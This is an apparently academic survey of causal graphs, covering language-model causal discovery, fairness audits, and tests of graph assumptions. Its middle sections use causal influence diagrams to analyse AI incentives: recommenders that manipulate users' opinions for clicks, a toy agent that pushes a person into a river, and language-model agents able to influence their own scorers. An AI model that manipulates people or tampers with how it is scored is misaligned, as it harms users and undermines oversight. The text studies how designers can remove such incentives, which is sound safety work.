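| Method | Cerebral palsy | Gait | Coma | Food processing | Alzheimer's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
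| GES | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o without variable descriptions | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o with variable descriptions | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| GES and GPT-4o combined | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

No single source of arrows is reliable across the five graphs, and GPT-4o's score on food processing depends almost entirely on whether it is given descriptions of the variables. Batool and colleagues' combined method keeps the arrows that GES and GPT-4o both produce, and decides on the others by how well they fit the data and how consistently GPT-4o supports them. It does best on four of the five graphs, but the paper leaves unmeasured common causes to future work, so an analyst who uses the method still has to justify assuming that there are none.

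In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) asked 12 open-weight language models whether one variable directly causes another, for every ordered pair in six published graphs. The models proposed far too many arrows. They wrongly called 40% of indirect effects direct, and they also accepted 36% of true arrows when asked about them in reverse. In more than 80% of each kind of error, the model stated a confidence of at least 80%. On the largest graph, with 186 variables, the average F1 was 0.03.

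A reversed arrow can lead an analyst to adjust for an effect of the intervention as if it were a confounder. Extra arrows are therefore not always a safer mistake than missing ones, even though a missing arrow is the stronger assumption. The models also left out many true arrows. Even the larger models missed an average of between 40% and 52% on five of the six graphs.

A language model's failure to propose an arrow is poor evidence that the arrow is absent. Srivastava and colleagues tested this by forbidding a discovery algorithm to use arrows that a language model had not proposed. When they forbade 75% of those arrows, F1 on the Alzheimer's graph fell from 0.62 to 0.54.

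Newer models are better at drawing a causal graph that someone else has described than at working out the graph themselves. In *BEAMS* (2026), a set of tests for AI modeling tools, Metcalf and Schoenberg gave seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, sentences about causal links between invented nouns. The models turned 83% to 100% of these descriptions into the right diagram. When they had to supply the mechanisms that experts consider essential in a real situation, each passed at most one of three tests. These tests ignored extra arrows, so a model failed by leaving out something required or giving an effect the wrong sign. Three tests are few, and stronger models have appeared since. For now, Kumar and colleagues seem right to advise treating a language model's arrows as suggestions that need outside validation.

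### Reading arrows off a design

The designer of an AI system is in a better position than most analysts, because the designer chooses what the system observes and what it gets rewarded for. Causal influence diagrams make use of this knowledge. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define one as a causal graph with three kinds of nodes:

- A decision node is a choice that the agent makes. Arrows into it show what the agent can observe when it chooses.
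- A utility node is a quantity that the agent's training or programming rewards. It has no arrows out of it.
- A structure node is any other variable.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The recommendation is the decision, the person's fitness is the utility, and physical activity and step count are structure nodes. Activity affects fitness, but the system can observe only the step count from a fitness tracker.

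A decision node has no equation until the agent has a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action from what the agent observes. An optimal policy has the highest expected total utility. Influence diagrams originally helped people make decisions, but Everitt and colleagues use them to predict what a system will do if training makes it good at earning reward.

One such prediction concerns the variables that an agent would use as a means to reward. Let o be what the agent observes and U the total utility. Let X(d) be the value that a variable X would take under decision d, and let U(X(d)) be the utility if X took that value while everything else followed from the agent's actual decision. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for some observation o and decision d, every optimal policy gives

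E[U(X(d)) | o] ≠ E[U | o].

In other words, part of what the agent's decision does for its reward, it does by way of X.

The graph is enough to check whether a system could have an incentive to control a variable X, without the equations. In a graph with one decision, such an incentive is possible exactly when a directed path leads from the decision through X to a utility node. Otherwise, either the decision can't change X or changing X can't change the utility. A claim that a system has no incentive to control X therefore depends on the assumption that certain arrows are absent.

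### The content recommender

Everitt and colleagues apply this test to a system that chooses posts for a user. In their diagram, the user's original opinions affect a model of those opinions, which the system observes when it selects posts. The posts and the original opinions affect the user's later opinions. The posts and the later opinions affect clicks, which are the system's utility. A path runs from posts through later opinions to clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change what the user thinks. For example, posts that provoke strong emotions might make the user's clicks easier to predict.

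Suppose a feed of calm posts earns 5 clicks a day. A feed of provocative posts would earn 4 from the user as they are now, but it changes their opinions and then earns 7. A system rewarded for actual clicks does best with the provocative feed. If the user's opinions had stayed as they would under the calm feed, the provocative feed would have earned only 4. Because the provocative feed's effect on the user's opinions raises clicks from 4 to 7, the system has an instrumental control incentive on those opinions.

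The proposed redesign rewards the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The calm feed now scores 5 and the provocative one 4. Posts still affect later opinions, but those opinions no longer affect the reward, so the path through them is gone. This works only if the predictions reflect the user's original opinions. If the separate model learns from people whose opinions earlier posts have changed, those changes still affect the reward. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own.

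The redesign removes the system's incentive to change the user's opinions, but the system may still change them. If the provocative feed would earn 6 clicks from the original user instead of 4, the redesigned system would choose it and change the user's opinions as a side effect.

Some arrows in the diagram come from the design, since the designer knows what the system observes and how it earns reward. But the arrow from posts to opinions is a claim about people. This distinction matters more in another of the paper's examples, in which a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In the diagram, race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects their grades through the quality of their education. An accurate predictor therefore has an incentive to respond to race through the school. Everitt and colleagues prove that when such an incentive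 exists, every optimal policy violates counterfactual fairness. The predictor no longer has this incentive if the university drops high school from the inputs.

By contrast, the diagram implies that the predictor has no incentive to respond to gender, even though gender is one of its inputs. This conclusion depends on the assumption that gender doesn't affect grades, directly or indirectly, which nobody can infer from the predictor's design. A critic who thinks teachers grade men and women differently would add an arrow from gender to grades and get the opposite result.

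### Path-specific objectives

Sometimes a designer can't simply choose another reward. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what the agent should do to it and easy to cause harm by influencing it deliberately. A person's political beliefs are an example. The paper proposes rewarding the agent only for the effects of its actions that do not pass through the delicate variable.

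To do this, the designer first estimates how the delicate variable would develop without the agent's influence. They can simulate a default policy they trust, apply a rule about how the variable usually changes, or hold the variable at its current value. They then calculate the reward as if the variable had followed that course, and train the agent on that reward. The redesigned recommender uses the last method, with a frozen model of the user's opinions.

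In a simple test, an agent could reach an ice cream by a long path for a reward of 1 or by a short path for a reward of 10. A person blocked the short path, and the agent could push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushed the person and collected 10. An agent trained with the person's position held fixed took the long path, because pushing gained it nothing. But it would take the short path if the person fell in for another reason.

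Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a recommender whose users become more interested in whatever they see. The path-specific objective slowed the change in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop the change. Even random recommendations caused some change. The method therefore makes an agent safe only if the delicate variable is stable, meaning that influence not aimed at it is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues know of no general way to prove that a variable is stable.

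The reward is also hard to check because it depends on how opinions would have developed under one policy while the agent followed another. Experiments generally can't identify such an effect beyond a single time step. A designer can calculate it in a simulator, but only by adding assumptions about counterfactuals.

### How well this works for language-model agents

Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, reports that only a handful of projects have put these ideas to practical use. In any system, a path shows that an incentive is possible but not how strong it is, so a designer who finds one still has to measure the effect. The diagram of the recommender, for example, is the same whether changing the user's opinions would produce three extra clicks a day or one a year. Finding no path is a much stronger result, provided the missing arrows were correctly left out.

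The definitions also concern optimal policies, which seem to require an agent that knows what causes what. Carey discusses a theorem by Richens and Everitt that an agent that performs well under a wide enough range of interventions must have learned the causal structure of its environment. He notes that real systems are not that general, and that what they have learned is spread across their weights, where designers can't easily read it. Kumar and colleagues and Metcalf and Schoenberg also found limits in the language models they tested, which often gave wrong answers about direct causes and left out important mechanisms. An agent that makes similar errors may miss a profitable path or pursue one that does not exist.

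A system can follow an incentive without reasoning explicitly about causes. The recommenders in Farquhar and colleagues' simulation were small neural networks, and training repeatedly replaced the least successful with copies of the best. Under ordinary rewards, this process favored systems that made users' tastes more predictable. A system's poor answers to causal questions are therefore no reason to dismiss a path in the diagram. A missing path is less reassuring for a language model than for a system trained from scratch, because the model may have learned manipulative behavior from its training text, and removing the reward for that behavior does not ensure that it disappears.

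It is harder to know which arrows belong in the graph for an agent than for a recommender. A recommender can only choose posts, so its designer can list what the choice affects. An agent that can run commands and send messages may affect almost anything, including the people or programs that score its work. A graph that includes all these possible effects has paths through nearly every variable, so the test rules out very little. Designers can justify leaving out some arrows by restricting the agent's tools, but they have to verify that the restrictions hold.

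Finally, the arrows may change over time. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that causal diagrams are poorly suited to such changes, and their criterion covers a single decision. A language-model agent may take hundreds of steps, and it can change its own situation by writing a script or saving a note that it reads later. Treating the whole policy as one decision fits the theorem, but it hides what the agent can influence partway through a task. Teams using these diagrams should redraw them whenever the agent gets a new tool, a longer memory or a different source of reward.

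## How the same data support opposite conclusions

Two analysts can do correct arithmetic on the same records and still disagree about whether an intervention helps, because they assume different causal graphs. In an invented example, a company ran 2,000 sessions in which an AI agent worked on a task. For each session, the company recorded whether a human reviewed the agent's actions, whether the session was flagged as hard, and whether the agent succeeded.

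| | Flagged hard | Easy | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 480 of 800 succeeded (60%) | 190 of 200 (95%) | 670 of 1,000 (67%) |
| Unreviewed | 100 of 200 (50%) | 720 of 800 (90%) | 820 of 1,000 (82%) |

Overall, reviewed sessions succeeded 15 percentage points less often than unreviewed ones. But they succeeded 10 points more often among hard sessions and 5 points more often among easy ones. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs because 80% of the reviewed sessions were hard, compared with 20% of the unreviewed ones. Whether the company should keep review depends on why the reviewed sessions were harder.

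### One table, two graphs

One possibility is that a dispatcher judged each task before it began and sent most of the hard ones to reviewers. The graph then has arrows from hardness to review, from hardness to success and from review to success. If hardness is the only confounder, the analyst should adjust for it. Half of all the sessions were hard, so hard and easy sessions each get a weight of 0.5:

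Success if every session is reviewed: (0.5 × 60%) + (0.5 × 95%) = 77.5%

Success if no session is reviewed: (0.5 × 50%) + (0.5 × 90%) = 70%

Effect of review: 77.5% - 70% = +7.5 points

Another possibility is that the agent's software sets the flag at the end of a session if the agent had to redo much of its work. Reviewers interrupt the agent, which loses track of the task and repeats some steps. The arrow now runs from review to hardness, so hardness is a mediator. If nothing confounds review and success, perhaps because reviewers worked on a fixed rota that had nothing to do with the tasks, the total effect is the plain difference between the two rows:

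Effect of review: 67% - 82% = -15 points

In this graph, review raises the share of hard sessions from 20% to 80%. At the success rates of unreviewed sessions, that change alone would lower overall success from 82% to 58%. Review also raises success in both easy and hard sessions, which brings the overall rate back up to 67%. An analyst who adjusts for hardness counts this improvement but misses the loss caused by making more sessions hard.

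The table can't support one graph over the other. Each graph has an arrow between every pair of variables, so neither implies an independence that the data could contradict, and both would fit any other table equally well.

### A hidden cause of hardness and success

In the second graph, the comparison within each group answers the narrower question of whether review helps in a session that is hard anyway, but only if no unrecorded variable affects both hardness and success. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 reviewed sessions and 400 of the 1,000 unreviewed ones began with unclear instructions, and that nobody recorded this. The table below splits the sessions by whether the instructions were clear and reproduces every number in the first table.

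| Instructions | Flag | Reviewed | Unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear | Hard | 200 of 400 succeeded (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Clear | Hard | 280 of 400 (70%) | none |
| Unclear | Easy | none | 150 of 200 (75%) |
| Clear | Easy | 190 of 200 (95%) | 570 of 600 (95%) |

Among sessions with the same instructions and the same flag, review makes no difference. The apparent gains of 10 and 5 points come entirely from how the analyst grouped the sessions. Hardness is now a collider, because review and unclear instructions both cause it. Without review, only sessions with unclear instructions became hard, but with review, many sessions with clear instructions did too. So the analyst who looks only at hard sessions compares a reviewed group in which half the instructions were clear with an unreviewed group in which none were.

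The total effect is still -15 points because unclear instructions were equally common with and without review. The entire effect now runs through hardness, which lowers success by 25 points and is 60 points more common under review. In the first graph, the same hidden cause would not bias the estimate as long as it influenced the dispatcher only through the flag, because adjusting for the flag would then remove all the confounding.

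### What would decide between the graphs

The company could start by finding out when the flag was recorded. If the dispatcher set it before assigning a reviewer, review can't have caused it, and the second graph is wrong. The effect still may not be +7.5 points, because the dispatcher may also have used unrecorded information. If the software set the flag at the end, hardness may be partly a cause of review and partly a result of it. In that case, neither graph is right, and the analyst needs a measure of hardness from before the session.

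Random assignment would be more decisive. If a coin flip decides which of the next few hundred sessions get a review, the first graph predicts that reviewed sessions will succeed 7.5 points more often, and the second predicts that they will succeed 15 points less often. The first also predicts that sessions flagged as hard will be equally common with and without review, while the second predicts that the shares will remain near 80% and 20%.

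### Berkeley again

The Berkeley admissions data have the same pattern as the session table, with sex in place of review and department in place of hardness. Adjusting for department turned the gap in men's favor into a slight gap in women's favor. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022) describes this as confounding rather than discrimination. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) treats department as a mediator, as Pearl did.

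The mediator graph is more plausible because choosing a department can't change an applicant's sex. Adjusting for department therefore changes the estimand from the total effect of sex on admission to the part of that effect that does not pass through the choice of department. The difference matters in court because, as Binkyte and her co-authors explain, liability for discrimination typically depends on whether the outcome would have been different but for the protected characteristic.

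Anyone who concludes from the adjusted figures that Berkeley was fair makes two further assumptions. The first is a value judgment, that it is acceptable for sex to affect admission through department. Kilbertus calls a mediator accepted in this way a resolving variable. He warns that accepting it is a strong normative claim, because departments may themselves have had discriminatory policies or been hostile to women. Loftus and colleagues point out that the original Berkeley study did not consider the question settled either, since it concluded that women were "shunted by their socialisation and education" toward more crowded and less well-funded fields.

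The other assumption, a factual one, is that no hidden variable affects both the choice of department and admission. Suppose the women who applied to a department were better prepared than the men who did. Equal admission rates would then conceal discrimination, just as the unclear instructions distorted the comparison of hard sessions. Counts of applicants and admissions by sex and department can't show whether the women were better prepared.

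### Two graphs with different fairness verdicts

Kilbertus also shows that data can leave the fairness of a predictor undecided even when everyone agrees on which variables are acceptable. Let Z be a protected attribute that is 1 or -1 with equal probability, let Y be an outcome that is also 1 or -1, and let X₁ and X₂ be two recorded features. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability. Two causal models could have produced the data:

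- In the first, Z affects X₁, which is normally distributed around Z + 1 with probability σ(2Z) and around Z - 1 otherwise. X₁ then affects Y, which is 1 with probability σ(2X₁). The other feature is X₂ = X₁ - Z.
- In the second, Z affects Y, which is 1 with probability σ(2Z). Y then affects X₂, which is normally distributed around Y. The other feature is X₁ = Z + X₂.

X₁ is the best score for predicting Y in both models. This follows directly in the first model. In the second, Z contributes 2Z to the log-odds that Y is 1 and X₂ contributes 2X₂, for a total of 2X₁. X₁ also has the same distribution for each value of Z in both models, so the models agree on the joint distribution of all the variables, including the score.

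Suppose everyone accepts X₁ as a fair basis for decisions, perhaps because it measures a relevant qualification. In the first model, the protected attribute affects the score only through X₁, so the predictor does not discriminate. In the second, the best predictor combines Z itself with X₂, and neither path goes through X₁, so the predictor does discriminate. Kilbertus concludes that no criterion based only on the joint distribution can determine in general whether a predictor discriminates in this sense.

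This example is more fragile than the session table. The two models generally imply different independences and agree here only because the numbers match exactly, much like the cancellation that caused the PC algorithm's error. Kilbertus replies that we should expect such coincidences with predictors, because designers build them as exact functions of their inputs.

### The law school example

The paper that introduced counterfactual fairness shows how much an analyst may have to assume to get a usable predictor. Kusner and colleagues used a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools to predict first-year grades from race, sex, earlier grades and entrance test scores. They describe three levels of assumption, each stronger than the one before:

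- Level 1 uses only recorded features that race and sex do not affect. It requires little causal knowledge, but here it leaves no features at all.
- Level 2 postulates an unobserved variable, the student's knowledge, which affects both sets of grades and the test score but is independent of race and sex. The predictor uses an estimate of it.
- Level 3 treats each grade or score as a sum of a part due to race and sex and a remainder that belongs to the student. The analyst predicts the earlier grades and the test score from race and sex, subtracts the predictions, and uses what is left.

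They compared the resulting predictors with two ordinary ones by root mean squared error, for which lower is better.

| Predictor | What it uses | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | All features, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | Earlier grades and test score | 0.894 |
| Level 2 | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Level 3 | Remainders of earlier grades and test score | 0.918 |

Level 3 has a slightly lower error than Level 2, but this is not evidence that its stronger assumptions are true. The error measures how closely a predictor matches first-year grades, and Kusner and colleagues believe that race and sex have influenced those grades. The full predictor may therefore have a lower error partly because it reproduces this influence.

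The fairness judgments also depend on the causal model. To test the two ordinary predictors, Kusner and colleagues assumed the Level 2 model was true and used it to generate students with a different race or sex. Both predictors gave different results when race changed, though the unaware one was closer to fair. Changing sex made little difference, because sex had only a weak effect on grades and test scores in the fitted model. Once a causal model has passed the available tests, Kusner and colleagues regard its remaining assumptions as conjecture that new data may overturn.

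### When algorithms draw the graphs

Using a discovery algorithm to choose the graph doesn't settle such disagreements, because a feature may be an effect of the protected attribute in some of the graphs that the algorithm can't distinguish and not in others. But Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, prove that if an analyst knows from outside the data that nothing else in the graph causes the protected attribute, they can achieve counterfactual fairness as if the whole graph were known. The result assumes no hidden confounders and no selection bias. In the session table, the time at which the flag was set similarly fixes the direction of the one disputed arrow.

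Learned graphs can differ a great deal. In *Causality-Aided Trade-off Analysis for Machine Learning Fairness*, Ji, Ma and colleagues (2023) used one algorithm to learn six graphs of how 12 methods for making predictors fairer affect accuracy, fairness and robustness. Each of the three datasets had two graphs, one for each protected attribute. Each graph had 46 variables and about 138 arrows, but only 14 arrows appeared in all six. The two graphs from the same dataset overlapped by 30% to 50%.

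Some of this disagreement may be real, because the graphs in each pair concern different protected attributes, such as sex and race, and the same method may affect them differently. Ji and colleagues also asked six PhD students to check samples from the graphs, and the students rejected only 2% to 10% of the arrows. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the students saw finished graphs and marked what they disagreed with, so they may have accepted any arrow that seemed plausible. Most of the arrows in two quite different graphs could pass such a check.

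A small difference between causal graphs can reverse a finding of discrimination. *Causal Discovery for Fairness* (Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2023) applied four causal discovery algorithms to court records from Broward County, Florida, known as the COMPAS data after a risk score used there, to estimate how race affects whether the records show a new violent offense within two years. The estimated total effect ranged from 5 to 12.5 percentage points to the disadvantage of non-white defendants, depending on the graph. Two algorithms found a direct arrow from race to reoffending, and two did not.

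Binkytė and colleagues also estimated indirect discrimination, which they defined as the effect of race through age and sex. The PC algorithm could not determine the direction of the arrow between race and age. Assuming that race affects age, the estimate was 9.6 points against non-white defendants. Reversing only that arrow changed the estimate to 6.4 points in their favor.

Neither direction is believable, since a person's race doesn't determine their age and their age doesn't determine their race. The two are probably associated because of who ends up in court records, as in the earlier example of police stops. The reversal shows how sensitive the estimate is, but an analyst with basic knowledge of the subject would have rejected both graphs.

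A change of sign can also be noise. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) compared an expert's graph with a learned one on records of 299 heart failure patients. The direct effect of gender on death was -6.9 percentage points under the expert's graph and +3.2 under the learned one, and the indirect effect also changed sign. But the standard deviations under the expert's graph exceeded 39 points, and neither direct effect was distinguishable from zero. The difference in the variables' roles is more telling. All but one of the mediators in the expert's graph became confounders in the learned graph, which is the same disagreement as in the session table.

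### Working with several graphs at once

An analyst who can't choose a causal graph can report how the answer varies across the plausible ones. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) resamples the data many times and runs a discovery algorithm on each sample, within limits that the analyst sets. It then audits the predictor under every resulting graph by measuring the share of people whose prediction would flip if their protected attribute were different.

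On simulated data, the conclusion depended heavily on those limits. The table shows the results for one classifier, among people who originally received a negative prediction.

| What the analyst tells the algorithm | Predictions that flip | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.5% | 0% to 60% |
| The attribute comes before both features | 57.9% | 50% to 66.7% |
| The attribute does not directly affect the first feature | 0.4% | 0% to 6.7% |

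The attribute did come first in the simulation, so the last answer is badly wrong, yet it has the narrowest interval. The interval reflects only the differences among graphs that fit the analyst's limits, so a mistaken limit can make the audit's result look more certain.

Sensible limits on the causal graph can also make an audit more informative. Valério and colleagues found no clear sign of discrimination against women in predictions of income from US census data when they set no limits. Once they specified that traits such as sex and age come before education and work, they found discrimination with high confidence. For the COMPAS data, they also ruled out arrows among race, age and sex, which removes the choice that reversed Binkytė and colleagues' result. They found that between 27% and 42% of the white defendants whom the classifiers expected not to reoffend would have received the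 opposite prediction had they been Black. These results still depend on the assumption that there are no hidden variables.

*When Worlds Collide* (Russell, Kusner and colleagues, 2017) proposed building a predictor that is fair under several causal models at once. Exact fairness under all of them is usually too strict a requirement. Suppose one model implies that group membership adds 1 point to a test score, and another implies that it adds 2. A non-member who scores 50 must then get the same prediction as a member who scores 51 under the first model, and as a member who scores 52 under the second. To be fair under both, the predictor must give members with 51 and 52 the same prediction. The same argument applies to any starting score, so if scores are whole numbers, everyone must get the same prediction, which makes the predictor useless.

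Russell and colleagues therefore allow a small difference, ε, between a person's prediction and the prediction for their counterfactual version. If a causal model gives only probabilities for the counterfactual version, the difference may exceed ε with probability at most δ. Training minimizes

average prediction error + λ × (sum over the models of the average excess over ε).

The excess is zero for anyone whose two predictions differ by ε or less. A larger λ puts more weight on fairness. Russell and colleagues chose the smallest λ that met the condition for 95% of people in both candidate models.

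Stricter fairness limits, meaning smaller values of ε, reduce accuracy. On the law school data, with Levels 2 and 3 as the two models, error rose as ε shrank. On the COMPAS data, predictors with strict limits were clearly more accurate than giving everyone the same prediction, but accuracy approached that of an unconstrained predictor only as ε grew. The guarantee also covers only the listed models. If they all omit the same causal arrow, a predictor can satisfy every one of them and still be unfair.

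Later work relaxes the requirement to satisfy every graph. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) uses a coarser graph whose nodes are groups of variables, so the analyst has fewer arrows to establish. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) addresses a harder task, finding an action that would change the decision about a particular person, and gives some graphs more weight than others. It also describes fairness work that weights each graph by how well it fits the data.

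Russell and colleagues had argued against averaging the best predictors for each model, because the result may be unfair to a person under every model. Weighting by fit has another weakness when the graphs fit equally well. The two graphs for the session table would get equal weight, and averaging their effects of review, +7.5 and -15, gives -3.75, which is not the effect under either graph.

The company also can't find a compromise that suits both graphs, because it should keep review if one is correct and drop it if the other is. If it had to decide immediately and wanted to limit the worst case, it would drop review, since that could lower success by 7.5 points, while keeping it could lower success by 15. But it would do better to check when the flag was set before deciding.

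## Testing assumptions and bounding those that cannot be tested

The session table fits both graphs of the review sessions because each graph has an arrow between every pair of variables. The company can make the graphs testable by recording a fourth variable that has no arrow to some of the others.

### Deriving an independence

Suppose the company also knows how many reviewers were on duty. Half of the 2,000 sessions took place on fully staffed days, when 60% of sessions got a review, and half on short-staffed days, when 40% did. Let W be staffing, H the hardness flag, R review and S success. In the first graph, the dispatcher sends hard tasks to reviewers, so the arrows are W → R, H → R, H → S and R → S. The graph has no arrow between W and H or from W to S.

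Each variable depends only on its direct causes, so the probability of any combination of values is

P(w, h, r, s) = P(w) × P(h) × P(r | w, h) × P(s | r, h).

To find the probability of success in sessions with a given staffing, flag and review status, the analyst divides by the probability of those three values, P(w) × P(h) × P(r | w, h). This leaves

P(s | w, h, r) = P(s | r, h).

The graph implies that hard sessions with a review succeed equally often on fully staffed and short-staffed days, and that the same holds for the other combinations of flag and review.

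If the rates differ, the graph is wrong. Reviewers may hurry when they are short-staffed, which would add an arrow from W to S. Or the dispatcher may also use an unrecorded impression of each task. In that case, only the worst-looking hard tasks would get a review on short-staffed days, and they would fail more often, so the test can reveal some hidden confounding.

The first graph also implies that staffing and hardness are independent, which helps to decide between the two graphs. In the second graph, review makes sessions hard, so more reviewers mean more hard sessions. The share of hard sessions would be (0.6 × 80%) + (0.4 × 20%) = 56% on fully staffed days and 44% on short-staffed ones. Under the first graph, it would be 50% on both. With 1,000 sessions on each kind of day, chance is very unlikely to produce a 12-point gap. But the comparison assumes that the same kinds of task arrive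 on both. If short-staffed days are mostly weekends, with easier tasks, hardness would vary with staffing even if review had no effect on it.

### Comparing a graph with random ones

In general, a variable is independent of everything it does not affect, directly or indirectly, once its direct causes are known. A large graph can imply thousands of such independences, and real data rarely satisfy them all. Some fail because of hidden confounders, and others are wrongly rejected by the statistical tests. In simulations from *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2023), tests rejected up to 20% of the independences that the true graph implied, even after standard corrections for multiple testing.

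A count of failures therefore means little without something to compare it with. Eulig and colleagues compare the graph with random versions of itself:

1. List the independences that the graph implies and count how many fail in the data.
2. Keep the arrows in place but shuffle the variable names among the nodes, and count the failures again. Repeat this many times.
3. Find the share of shuffled graphs with no more failures than the original. If it is 5% or less, the original is significantly better than random.
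4. Find the share of shuffled graphs that imply exactly the same independences as the original. If it is more than 5%, the test is uninformative, because that many shuffled graphs will tie with the original whatever the data show.

Shuffling the names doesn't change the graph's shape, so every version implies the same number of independences, with the same number of variables held fixed. The counts are therefore comparable.

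The fourth step matters most for small graphs. Four names can be assigned to four nodes in 24 ways. For the first graph with staffing, only the original labeling implies its independences, which is 1 in 24, or 4.2%, so the graph can pass or fail at the 5% level. In the second graph, swapping hardness and success leaves the implied independences unchanged. The share is then 2 in 24, or 8.3%, which is above that level, so the permutation test can't give a useful result. The company can still check directly whether hardness varies with staffing.

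Eulig and colleagues applied the test to three graphs that experts broadly accept or that follow from a system's design.

| Graph | Variables | Arrows | Observations | Implied independences that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein signaling in human immune cells | 11 | 19 | 853 | 8% |
| Fuel consumption of cars | 6 | 9 | 398 | 50% |
| Delays in software services | 39 | 40 | 432 | 22% |

All three graphs were significantly better than random, even the car graph, though half of the independences it implied failed. An analyst who insisted on the usual 5% error rate would have rejected all three graphs.

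The researchers also simulated experts with partial knowledge by scrambling some of the arrows. On these three datasets, a graph typically failed if the expert knew the arrows among 80% of the variables or fewer. Graphs that two discovery algorithms learned from the protein data were also no better than random. The standard is therefore harder to meet than it sounds, but a graph can meet it and still have many wrong arrows.

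### The graph of software services

The third graph comes from the structure of a web application. If one service calls another and waits for a reply, a delay in the second causes a delay in the first. Engineers therefore get a causal graph of delays by reversing the arrows in the diagram of which service calls which. The graph leaves out causes of delay that aren't in that diagram, such as a server that two services share.

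Orchard, Faller and Janzing (2026), in *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events*, tested a reversed service graph against a stricter standard, that it is the true graph. Their method relies on the principle that weak anomalies rarely cause strong ones. Suppose the graph shows service B as the only cause of delays in service A. One day B has a delay of a size that occurs one time in 10, and A has one of a size that occurs one time in 10,000. If the graph is right and A is working normally, the chance of such a jump is typically no more than about (1/10,000) ÷ (1/10), or 1 in 1,000. A single incident can therefore be strong evidence against a graph, if the analyst knows which service the trouble began in, or at least how many it could have begun in.

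The service graph again did better than random in the permutation test. But during heavy traffic, the new tests rejected it as the true graph for almost all the anomalies. They rejected the graph of a laboratory light experiment, whose causal structure is well understood, no more often than chance would explain. The version of the tests that Orchard and colleagues used on these data assumes that no two variables are connected by more than one route. If the services break that condition, the tests could reject even a correct graph. Still, engineers who use the reversed graph to trace the cause of an outage have reason to check the results.

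### Negative controls

A negative control is an outcome that suspected confounders probably affect but the intervention cannot. If the intervention seems to affect it, the comparison is biased. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of policy studies that look for an effect before the policy began. Finding one suggests that the places that adopted the policy already differed from the rest.

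The agent's first step could serve as a negative control for the review sessions if reviewers join only after that step. If the agent already makes more mistakes on it in sessions that later get a review, those sessions were harder from the start, and the raw difference of -15 points is not the effect of review. The control is invalid if the agent's input indicates from the beginning that a reviewer will join, because that information might change its first step.

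*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) applies the idea to experiments in which language models simulate human participants. The researcher gives the model a short description of a person, presents one of two conditions and compares the answers. But the condition may also change who the model imitates, by altering traits the description doesn't specify. The paper proposes asking the simulated people about stable traits, such as demographics, that the condition should not change. If 40% say they are over 50 under one condition and 55% do under the other, the model is imitating different groups of people, so their answers to the main question are not comparable.

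A good control is affected by the hidden differences but not by the intervention. Age would be a poor control if the simulated people differed mainly in their politics. Finding no difference in the control is therefore reassuring only about confounders that would have affected it.

Some checks that look similar show even less. *CleanScore* (2026) describes an audit of whether a model has an advantage on a benchmark's public questions, perhaps because it saw them in training. The audit compares the model's scores on the original questions with its scores on newly written versions. As a placebo check, the auditor picks one new version at random, labels it as the original, and recalculates the gap in scores. This gap averages zero over all possible labels by arithmetic, so any other average reveals an error in the code. But a zero does not show that the real originals are as difficult as the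 new versions, which is the assumption the audit depends on.

Data from several sites allow another check for hidden confounders. *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (2025) assumes that how cases get the intervention and how outcomes arise vary independently from site to site. If the two appear to vary together, a hidden confounder is a likely reason.

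### What the tests cannot settle

Passing a test is often weak evidence for an assumption because the test had little chance of detecting a violation. The first graph implies that staffing does not affect success among hard sessions with a review. There are 450 of these sessions on fully staffed days and 350 on short-staffed ones. If hurried reviewers lower the success rate by 5 percentage points, a standard test at the 5% level will detect this only about 30% of the time. An analyst who reports that the graph passed should also report how large a violation the test could have detected.

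Other assumptions are almost impossible for data to contradict. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) allows for a hidden cause of both department choice and admission, such as how well prepared an applicant is. Without that hidden cause, a graph with no direct arrow from sex to admission implies that men and women have equal admission rates within each department. With it, the graph implies only that, for each department, two shares add up to at most 1: the share of all male applicants who applied there and were admitted, and the share of all female applicants who applied there and were rejected. The same limit holds with the sexes exchanged.

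This is because, if sex has no direct effect, the same fraction of men and women would be admitted to that department if they applied. The admitted men come from that fraction, and the rejected women come from the rest. But the sum can exceed 1 only if more than half of all men or more than half of all women applied to the same department. This is very unlikely with 101 departments, so the data had little chance of contradicting the graph.

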